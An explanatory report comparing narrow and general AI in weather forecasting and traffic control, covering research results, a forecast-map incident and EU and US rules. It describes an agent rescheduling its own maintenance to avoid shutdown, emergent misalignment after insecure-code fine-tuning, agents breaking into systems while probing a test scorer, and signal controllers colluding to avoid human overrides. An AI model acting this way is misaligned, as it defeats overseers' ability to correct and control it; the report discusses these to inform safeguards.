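Bodnar and colleagues tested Aurora on past data. *Xaurora* (2026) lists three public versions that other people can now run, including one fine-tuned for operational forecasting. *Xaurora* also describes small changes that let Aurora generate many possible forecasts.

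### A language model with a weather model as its tool

A language model would be a very slow replacement for a weather model. GraphCast returns about 236 million numbers for each six-hour step. A language model writing 100 numbers a second would need 27 days to produce one step.

It makes more sense for the language model to use the weather model as a tool. Suppose a city's events office asks whether Saturday's river festival should go ahead. An agent built on a language model could run a forecast, check the wind and rain near the river against the festival's safety limits, and write a recommendation. Google's Gemini app already does a simple version of this when it presents forecasts from WeatherNext 3.

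Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for traffic. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) presents a tool that lets engineers manage signal plans by chatting with a language model instead of entering every timing by hand. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a small neural network predicts queues, a language model reasons about the prediction, and a filter blocks unsafe actions. The paper calls direct real-time control by a language model "problematic" because the model's outputs can be inconsistent and may arrive too slowly.

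The forecasting model inside such a system is as narrow as before, but the system as a whole is less narrow. Suppose a weather office tells an agent to send out a flood briefing by 6 a.m., and a technician has scheduled maintenance on the agent's computer for 5 a.m. A weather model has no representation of maintenance, but a language model with access to the office calendar could work out that the maintenance would stop it from finishing the briefing. If it also had permission to edit the calendar, it could reschedule the maintenance.

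This agent would have the knowledge, the means and enough planning ability to interfere with its own shutdown. Whether it would do so depends on what it learned in training, which is much harder to check than its abilities. The office's most dependable remaining protection would be to withhold the agent's permission to edit the calendar.

The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) stresses that agents differ from earlier generative models because they can act on the systems they connect to. The first of its ten principles for managing agents is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For the flood briefing, that might mean access to only the forecast data and one mailing list.

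### The towns of Orangeotild and Whata Bod

General models can also cause accidents that a weather model couldn't. In January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, that included two towns that don't exist. It gave Orangeotild a 10% chance of high winds and indicated that Whata Bod, just to the south, would escape the stronger gusts.

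Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed a local office had used generative AI to create the base map, which had illegible city names. The AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* page dates the incident to 3 January. The office deleted the post two days later, the day the Washington Post asked about it.

A numerical weather model could not have made this mistake, because it doesn't produce place names. It returns values at points on a grid, and ordinary mapping software then looks up the towns at those points. An image generator draws the whole picture, including the lettering, so it can produce a plausible name for a town that doesn't exist. The wind forecast itself may have been correct.

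The harm seems to have been small because the forecast was mild. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen he didn't think the agency would use generative AI for a dangerous event, but he worried about public trust. People who distrust the map may also distrust the AI weather models, which he called "very different".

Such errors may continue. The agency lost hundreds of employees in the year before the incident, and its policy does not prohibit generative AI in public material, though such use is uncommon. An overworked office can save time with a general model, but someone still has to check details that used to be right automatically.

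### A language model at the junction

Setting a traffic light is a much smaller job than forecasting the weather, so a language model can do it directly. In *LLMLight*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a system that counts the vehicles in each lane and gives the counts to a language model as text, along with a description of the junction and advice to prioritize long queues. The model writes out its reasoning and picks one of four light patterns for the next 30 seconds.

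Lai and colleagues tried ordinary language models in this role, then trained their own, LightGPT. They collected GPT-4's reasoning on simulated traffic and kept the examples whose decisions a separate network rated best. They trained smaller language models to imitate those examples, then trained them further to prefer highly rated decisions.

The table gives the average journey time in seconds in simulations of districts in two Chinese cities.

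| Controller | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 482 | 616 |
| Simple rule that favours roads under the most pressure | 282 | 325 |
| Best reinforcement learning controller | 275 | 304 |
| GPT-3.5 | 537 | 463 |
| GPT-4 | 275 | 319 |
| Largest LightGPT | 274 | 311 |

In Jinan, GPT-4 did about as well as the best specialised controller, without any training on traffic signals. GPT-3.5 did worse there than fixed timings. In Hangzhou, the specialised controller clearly outperformed the language models, but it also received information from neighbouring junctions, which they did not.

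These results come from a simulator. Fifteen people, including traffic police and experienced drivers, also reviewed LightGPT's decisions in five situations and approved of them. At the time, Lai and colleagues were still planning to use the system on real roads.

A later system is in use on real roads. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Traffic-R1* that their language model helps run ten junctions, used by more than 55,000 drivers each day, in the commercial centre of a large Chinese city. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

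On an ordinary day, a separate program predicts the next day's traffic and Traffic-R1 drafts a signal plan, which human experts review before it takes effect. After a crash or similar incident, the model can adjust the lights immediately while experts supervise. Zou and colleagues write that fully online control by the model is "infeasible" in public infrastructure because of regulations and safety rules.

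The trial compared the system with manual control in alternate weeks for six weeks, during the weekday evening rush. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or about 9%, and the staff's daily work fell from over two hours to over half an hour. The paper's summary gives more cautious figures, saying that queues fell by more than 5% and the work by half. The trial doesn't establish that the junctions needed a language model, because it tested each method for only three weeks and didn't include an ordinary adaptive controller.

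### What still limits the signal model

Language models are attractive mainly because they can handle situations outside a signal controller's usual data. Zou and colleagues collected 200 incident reports from traffic departments. In one, a school bus has stopped in the eastbound lane to pick up students, and the correct response is to give the north–south road a green light. Traffic-R1 chose the correct response 85% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model, reached 93%. A rule based on queue lengths can't do the task because it doesn't take written reports as input.

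The limit on knowledge no longer holds for a language model that can read such reports. Unlike an ordinary signal controller, the model could read a message saying that a technician was coming to disconnect it, and could work out what that would mean.

The limit on actions still holds. In *LLMLight* and *Traffic-R1*, the language model can write any text, but the surrounding software accepts only one of four light patterns. The model could make the van wait at a red light, but it couldn't lock the roadside cabinet, copy itself to another computer, keep its power on or overrule the conflict monitor.

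The limit on planning is weaker. LightGPT gets a new description of the traffic for each decision and has no record of its earlier decisions, so it would have to work out any long plan again every 30 seconds. But in simulation, Traffic-R1's junctions can send written messages to their neighbours. A message could carry information from one decision to the next, although Zou and colleagues report no case of the model using messages for anything except traffic.

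Engineers can read the model's reasoning, which they can't do with most neural networks, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove the reasoning is sound. *ProcessLight* (2026) notes that training often rewards an entire chain of reasoning if the final decision is correct. A model might count the wrong queue, happen to choose the right light and become more likely to repeat the mistake. The coin-collecting agent's perfect score hid a similar problem. *ProcessLight* proposes checking each step against the traffic data instead.

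Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't analyse in detail how often invented information makes their model unstable across many junctions. The hardware still prevents conflicting green lights, so the likely harm is delay, for example if the model clears a path for an ambulance that doesn't exist.

### A narrow task doesn't make a narrow system

A language model that a city uses only for traffic lights keeps the rest of its knowledge. Training it on that one task can erase some of this knowledge, but developers often try to prevent that. Zou and colleagues designed Traffic-R1's training to preserve its general abilities so it could reason about unusual incidents and communicate with other junctions. They found that a more conventional training method made the model worse at general tests. So a city can't assume that training a general model only on traffic has made it narrow.

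Training on a narrow task can also change a general model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw, without comment or warning.

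The model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new examples. When the researchers asked it questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people with harmless questions. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

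In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in the same way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model is affected by the apparent intention behind the answers. Training it to harm unsuspecting users seems to make it more malicious in general.

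The team found the same effect with training data other than code. They trained models to continue lists of numbers, using answers from a model they had instructed to be evil. Many of the numbers had unpleasant associations, such as 666. These models also gave malicious answers, especially when the format of the question resembled the training examples. Testing a fine-tuned traffic signal model only by chatting with it might therefore miss a problem that would appear with the input format it uses in operation.

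The harmful examples in this experiment were deliberate, so the results don't mean that training a language model on good traffic decisions would make it malicious. The models trained on secure code are a closer comparison. Betley and colleagues also describe the behaviour that the harmful examples produced as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it isn't evidence that the models were planning to escape.

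A more plausible risk at a junction comes from models that learn to exploit flaws in their scoring. Betley and colleagues cite another group that found the same effect after training models to do this. A signal controller that leaves a side street on red forever is exploiting such a flaw. In an ordinary controller, this behavior can affect only the lights, but if a language model runs the signals and also writes reports for the city's engineers, it might affect the reports too. Betley and colleagues did not test traffic models, so this remains a possibility to check.

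General agents have also gone beyond a bounded task in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

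### Why developers want breadth and autonomy

If narrow tools are easier to control, developers could keep building them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal for very advanced AI in 2012. He suggested it work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Google's Green Light also works this way, since engineers decide whether to accept its recommendations.

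Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that agents would outperform tools. Requiring a person to approve every step slows a system down, so businesses have a reason to remove that person. An agent can also learn more effectively because it can choose which information to collect and which calculations to run.

In Zou and colleagues' simulations of traffic signals, each junction makes a decision every 20 seconds. At that pace, ten junctions would produce 1,800 decisions an hour, leaving an operator two seconds to approve each one. The city in their trial avoided this problem by having experts approve a whole day's plan in advance. But that doesn't work for a crash that nobody predicted, and the model has the most freedom during incidents.

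Developers are also under pressure to make systems broader. Bengio and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI systems are generalists because learning about many subjects lets a system reason by analogy between them. Such a system may also gain skills that nobody trained it to have, and some of these could be dangerous if its goals are wrong.

Results from Aurora support part of this argument. For air pollution forecasts, fine-tuning the broadly trained model reduced errors by an average of 54% compared with training a new model from scratch. Adding more varied data also improved its forecasts, especially of extreme values. However, all of this data described physical systems. The fact that climate simulations helped Aurora forecast the weather is no reason to think that training on novels or computer code would also help.

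In traffic control, a general model's advantage depends on whether the specialised controller has been trained on local data. When Zou and colleagues moved the best reinforcement learning controller to Jinan without retraining it, the average journey took 347 seconds, compared with 270 for their general model, Traffic-R1. After training on the Jinan data, the same specialised controller reduced the average to 247 seconds. When retrained, it had shorter average journeys than Traffic-R1 on three of the five traffic datasets, although Zou and colleagues write that their model outperforms even the retrained controllers.

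So a city with enough data and time to train a controller for its own streets may still do better with a specialised one. A language model is more attractive to a city that wants its controller to work immediately or respond to written reports. According to *Chat2SPaT*, however, fixed timings are still the most common method, mainly because they are cheap and reliable.

Specialised models have a stronger position in weather forecasting. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow systems can be better in their own field than powerful generalists. The AI models that ECMWF, NOAA and the National Hurricane Center use for forecasts are all specialised weather models, as is WeatherNext 3. In October 2026, researchers who wanted a better forecasting model still started from Aurora, which *Xaurora* calls competitive with the leading physics-based and AI models.

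The size of the tasks helps explain the difference. A few lines of text can describe the traffic at a junction, and only one choice is needed in return, so a language model has little trouble with the format. Describing the atmosphere takes hundreds of millions of numbers, so specialized weather models should keep their place for some time. But general models can still be used in weather offices to run the weather model and write the warning.

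Bengio and colleagues suggest using a safe general system to generate training examples for a narrow one, which would capture some of the general model's benefits without installing it. For traffic, GPT-4's best decisions could train a small network that takes in only vehicle counts and returns only light patterns. LightGPT did learn from GPT-4, but its developers built it on other language models instead of a small network. A small network would keep all the limits of an ordinary signal controller, but unlike GPT-4, it couldn't recognize that a school bus has stopped in the road.

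### Could several narrow systems act as a general one?

Even if every system stays narrow, people might connect many of them. Carlsmith remarks that specialised systems can together act as a general one if they coordinate well enough. Similarly, a company can do far more than any one employee.

Connecting narrow systems doesn't by itself remove the limit. If a city feeds rain forecasts into its signal controllers so that the lights allow more braking time on wet roads, the combined system can still only predict rain and time lights. Neither part has any information about operators, and sharing the forecast doesn't add any.

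For a combination of narrow systems to act as a general system, it would need to cover many more skills, including dangerous ones such as hacking or persuasion. Something would also have to divide a new goal into tasks, choose a system for each and decide what to do with the results. If a person does this, that person remains in charge. If a fixed program does it, the combination can handle only the cases its programmers expected. A language model could do it for new goals, but then the general knowledge and planning would be in the language model, as they are in the agent that writes the flood briefing.

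Collusion is a different problem because nobody has to set it up. Bengio and colleagues explain that it is rational for two AI systems to work together at people's expense if that makes their goals easier to achieve. They apply this to both narrow and general agents, and worry especially about self-preserving agents with complementary skills.

To cooperate, each system needs a goal that the other can help with and some way to affect the other. It also needs either enough understanding to recognise the benefit or enough practice to find it by chance. A weather model doesn't meet the first condition, because its goal is to match past weather and no other system can help it do that.

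Two neighbouring signal controllers could learn to avoid human overrides together, without exchanging messages or having any representation of an operator. Suppose a city trains them on a shared score, and operators override both whenever the queue at junction A passes 20 vehicles. Only junction A has a camera. The controller at junction B could learn to hold traffic back so that the queue at A stays below 20, leaving drivers waiting at B, where operators can't see them.

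Testing each traffic-light controller separately might not reveal collusion between them, because the behaviour depends on both. The operators could still override the lights at any time. Narrow systems can collude in this weak way, but they can't help each other to stay switched on.

Language models could remove that protection. *CoLLMLight* tests language-model agents that reason about how to coordinate signals at different junctions, using four real-world road networks. In Traffic-R1, each junction runs a copy of the same model, and the junctions exchange written messages. Bengio and colleagues expect that copies of a superintelligent system might naturally collude because they would share the same goals. Today's traffic models are far less capable than that, but they can already communicate with one another in a shared language.

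Junctions can coordinate by exchanging traffic forecasts, as they do in the Surtrac system. A city that wants language models at its junctions to cooperate could limit their messages to the same kind of information, such as how many vehicles are coming and when they will arrive. A warning about an ambulance could be a fixed code. Engineers could then check every possible type of message before connecting the junctions.

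## What do laws, public inventories and incident records show about these systems?

The European Union and the US government both have rules for AI that could endanger people. Both sets of rules mention traffic control but not weather forecasting, which broadly fits the fact that signal controllers have more authority than forecasting systems.

There is less evidence about what happens in practice. The US government publishes inventories of its own AI, and public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but both omit much of what a safety inspector would want to know.

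### Traffic lights in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of bans, on systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can fall into this class. The first covers AI in products, such as toys and medical devices, when EU law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The second covers AI intended for certain uses in eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act.

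Point 2 of Annex III to the EU AI Act covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The rule exists because failures could put lives at risk "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary social and economic life, according to *Recital 55* of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

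Working somewhere near a road isn't enough to make a system high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies them to examples:

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
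|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes | No | Only provides insights |
| Links live water levels to lock management, to protect roads | Yes | Detects situations that can directly cause harm |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | Is a safety component of the water supply |
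| Forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid | No | Has no direct link to the potential harm |

A learned signal controller would therefore be high-risk, and so would a language model that chooses the lights. Google's Green Light probably wouldn't be, because it only makes recommendations.

The Commission's answers are more consistent than the reasons it gives for them. It excludes the flow analysis partly because traffic systems can function without it, but it includes a program that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, even though it accepts that a bridge can be managed without that program. The more useful test seems to be whether the system directly protects people from a physical danger.

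The Commission's traffic-light example makes no exception for junctions with a conflict monitor, which prevents conflicting greens. A developer might argue that timing software isn't a safety component at these junctions because the monitor already protects drivers, and the Commission excludes some predictive maintenance software for a similar reason. But a monitor doesn't prevent long waits, and the Commission names gridlock and blocked ambulances among the dangers of a faulty traffic system.

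### Weather forecasting is not on the list

INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice. Weather forecasting isn't one of them. The Act classifies systems by their use, so a forecasting model that influences whether a city evacuates can fall outside the high-risk rules even though software that controls the lights at one junction is covered.

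A weather model could still be classified as high-risk if someone sold it as a safety component. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI* explains that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and that providers can't avoid it with disclaimers or narrow descriptions.

A commercial rainfall model that automatically opens the gates of a drinking-water reservoir would be much closer to the Commission's sewage example than to an ordinary forecast. Wind forecasts that help people plan the electricity supply would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast of grid imbalances could mislead companies and affect the grid's stability, but it still doesn't class the forecasting system as high-risk.

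### The exemption for a "narrow procedural task"

Article 6(3) removes some Annex III systems from the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, such a system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. The first is that its provider intends it for a "narrow procedural task".

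The law firm Freshfields lists turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into predefined categories as examples of such tasks. Providers declare for themselves that the exemption applies.

A signal controller is narrow AI, but it doesn't fall under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because it decides for itself which road gets a green light. The exemption is for something like a clerical step, which leaves the important decision to somebody else.

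A program that sorts technicians' fault reports by junction would fit the wording much better, but it would hardly need the exemption because it probably isn't a safety component.

Freshfields also reports that the draft guidelines extend the high-risk class to agents that coordinate connected actions. A part of such a system may be left out of the class only if it is genuinely separable, does procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. So if a language model picks signal timings, a city couldn't exempt it by calling it one step in a longer process.

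### Later dates, and a separate route for aviation

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, including traffic lights, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. McCann FitzGerald notes that the obligations themselves are largely unchanged.

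Point 2 of Annex III refers only to road traffic, so it doesn't cover air traffic control. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components under that regulation. An agent that gave instructions to pilots would therefore fall mainly under aviation law.

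### The US test for "high-impact" AI

The closest US equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies' own use of AI. Cities and states run most American traffic lights, so the memorandum doesn't govern a signal controller that Pittsburgh installs.

AI is high-impact under the memorandum if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact even if a person approves each decision.

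OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The first includes safety-critical functions of "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". An agency can decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition, but an official must document the decision.

Weather forecasting isn't among the 15 categories, but a forecasting model could still meet the general definition of high-impact. NOAA's forecasters can compare AI guidance with physics-based forecasts before they issue a warning, so no single model is clearly the principal basis for the warning. If an understaffed office began issuing whatever one model predicted, that model could become high-impact without any change to its code.

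The FAA's planning tools raise a similar question. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports one participant's view that an AI project at the agency isn't focused on "safety critical functions". If that's right, the presumption wouldn't apply to that project, but the general definition still might. Participants have an interest in describing their work as low-risk, so the FAA would need to check how much its staff rely on the output.

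Agencies have to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. The deadline to comply was 3 April 2026. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. Limited pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but it doesn't exclude any system for being too simple. A tiny neural network that times the signals at one junction is therefore AI, while an actuated controller that follows a few fixed rules isn't. The definition would also have excluded the flight-plan software that failed in Britain in 2023 if an American agency had been running it.

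| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Intended use as a safety component in listed infrastructure | Output is a principal basis for action affecting rights or safety |
| AI that adjusts a city's traffic lights | High-risk | Not covered |
| AI in air traffic control | Mainly under aviation law | Presumed high-impact if it performs safety-critical functions |
| Weather model that advises forecasters | Probably not high-risk | Depends on how much forecasters rely on it |
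| Date for the main safety duties | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | 3 April 2026 |

### What the federal inventories count

US agencies also have to publish a list of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. One model can therefore have several entries. If NOAA adapted a single model to forecast both hurricanes and wildfire weather, it could reasonably report two use cases.

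The inventory covers projects still in development as well as recently retired ones. It leaves out most basic and applied research, but includes research aimed at a particular application for the agency or covered by an approved agreement to move it into operations. An experimental weather model might not appear until NOAA plans to use it.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611, compared with 1,757 the year before. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, divides them by stage:

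| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| In development or being acquired | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |

The remaining 338 are in none of these groups. Only about 29% of all entries were fully in use.

Agencies marked 445 entries as high-impact. They labeled another 110 as presumed high-impact but decided that these didn't meet the definition. A search for the words "high-impact" would wrongly include these 110 and give a total of 555.

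At most two of the 445 come from the departments responsible for weather and air traffic, Commerce (which includes NOAA) and Transportation (which includes the FAA). Twelve other agencies account for 443.

This low number doesn't show that their AI has little effect on safety. Many of the systems may only advise people, and the departments decide what counts as a principal basis. The inventory that the Department of Transportation (2022) first published in March 2022 also now covers only the period to 28 January 2026, before the FAA introduced its SMART system.

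The totals by topic are a poor guide to the number of weather and traffic systems. Across all agencies, 79 entries are listed under transportation, a much broader topic than traffic control. Weather is not among the ten largest topics, so forecasting models may be among the 758 entries under science or the 131 under energy and environment.

Counting NOAA's entries would not solve this problem, because the agency does much more than forecast the weather. The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* (2022) included NOAA projects on whale sounds and fisheries. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, the department renamed its list the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, but the new name does not make a program that recognises whale calls any less narrow.

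### How reliable are the inventories?

Agencies describe their own systems in these inventories, and they make mistakes. The Department of Transportation's inventory once listed a use of ChatGPT in the FAA's air traffic organisation. FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems* reports that the FAA called the entry an error, and that the department removed it after the outlet asked. A system that an agency forgot to report would be much harder to notice than a mistaken entry.

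The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that fifteen agencies update their inventories to include required information. Agencies can also withhold some entries. The Department of Transportation's *USDOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), written under an earlier memorandum, set out criteria for keeping safety-sensitive uses off the public list. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries across the government in the 2025 data.

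Agencies' safeguards may be better than the inventory suggests. For 318 of the 445 high-impact entries, AI Analytics found no statement about testing before deployment. But OMB required that answer only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and agencies submitted the inventory before the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards. Some of the blanks probably belong to projects that weren't yet running. AI Analytics rightly counts blanks as "not stated" rather than "no".

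### What incident records can show

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, many of them news articles that people submit. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically scans news stories. Both usually record a harm only after the press has reported it.

A reader would learn little about narrow AI from an unsorted count of search results for "traffic" or "weather". Self-driving cars belong in a separate count because their software drives one vehicle rather than controlling traffic. The remaining cases could involve a narrow model, a general model or conventional software.

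Neither the weather map with invented towns nor the UK air traffic failure counts as a failure of narrow AI. The map is in the AI Incident Database, but it came from a general image generator. The air traffic failure, which did far more harm, was caused by conventional software. Results from computer experiments, such as the tampered forecast for Hurricane Katrina, also don't belong in a count of real incidents.

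Failures of a narrow weather model would be especially hard to find in these records. Suppose a weather service underestimates a hurricane and ten people die after deciding to stay home. Newspapers will report the deaths and perhaps criticise the warning. To link the deaths to AI, someone would have to find out which models the forecasters relied on, whether the AI model was worse than the others, and whether a stronger warning would have persuaded those people to leave.

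An empty incident record is weak evidence of safety when people rarely trace the harm to its source. Suppose AI models contributed to ten harmful missed warnings, and each had a 5% chance of entering a database as an AI incident. The chance that none would appear is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had an 80% chance of appearing, as might be true of serious robotaxi crashes, that chance would be about one in ten million.

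Rare events make an AI system's reliability hard to judge even if every failure gets reported. For example, a weather model that misses 7% of dangerous storms would still have about a 5% chance of forecasting 40 in a row without a miss.

Traffic signals have a similar problem. Few newspapers would cover a long wait on a side street, and if a driver gives up, runs the red light and crashes, the crash report may list the driver as at fault without mentioning the wait.

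Operating records can be more useful. Weather centres can compare a model's past forecasts with the weather that followed, including bad forecasts that hurt nobody. Cities could check detector data for long waits and log every time an operator overrides the lights.

The AI Act should also produce better incident reports for traffic lights. Once the rules for Annex III uses apply in December 2027, Article 73 will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A traffic jam that clears by evening might not qualify. A weather model that only advises forecasters probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the duty wouldn't cover it.
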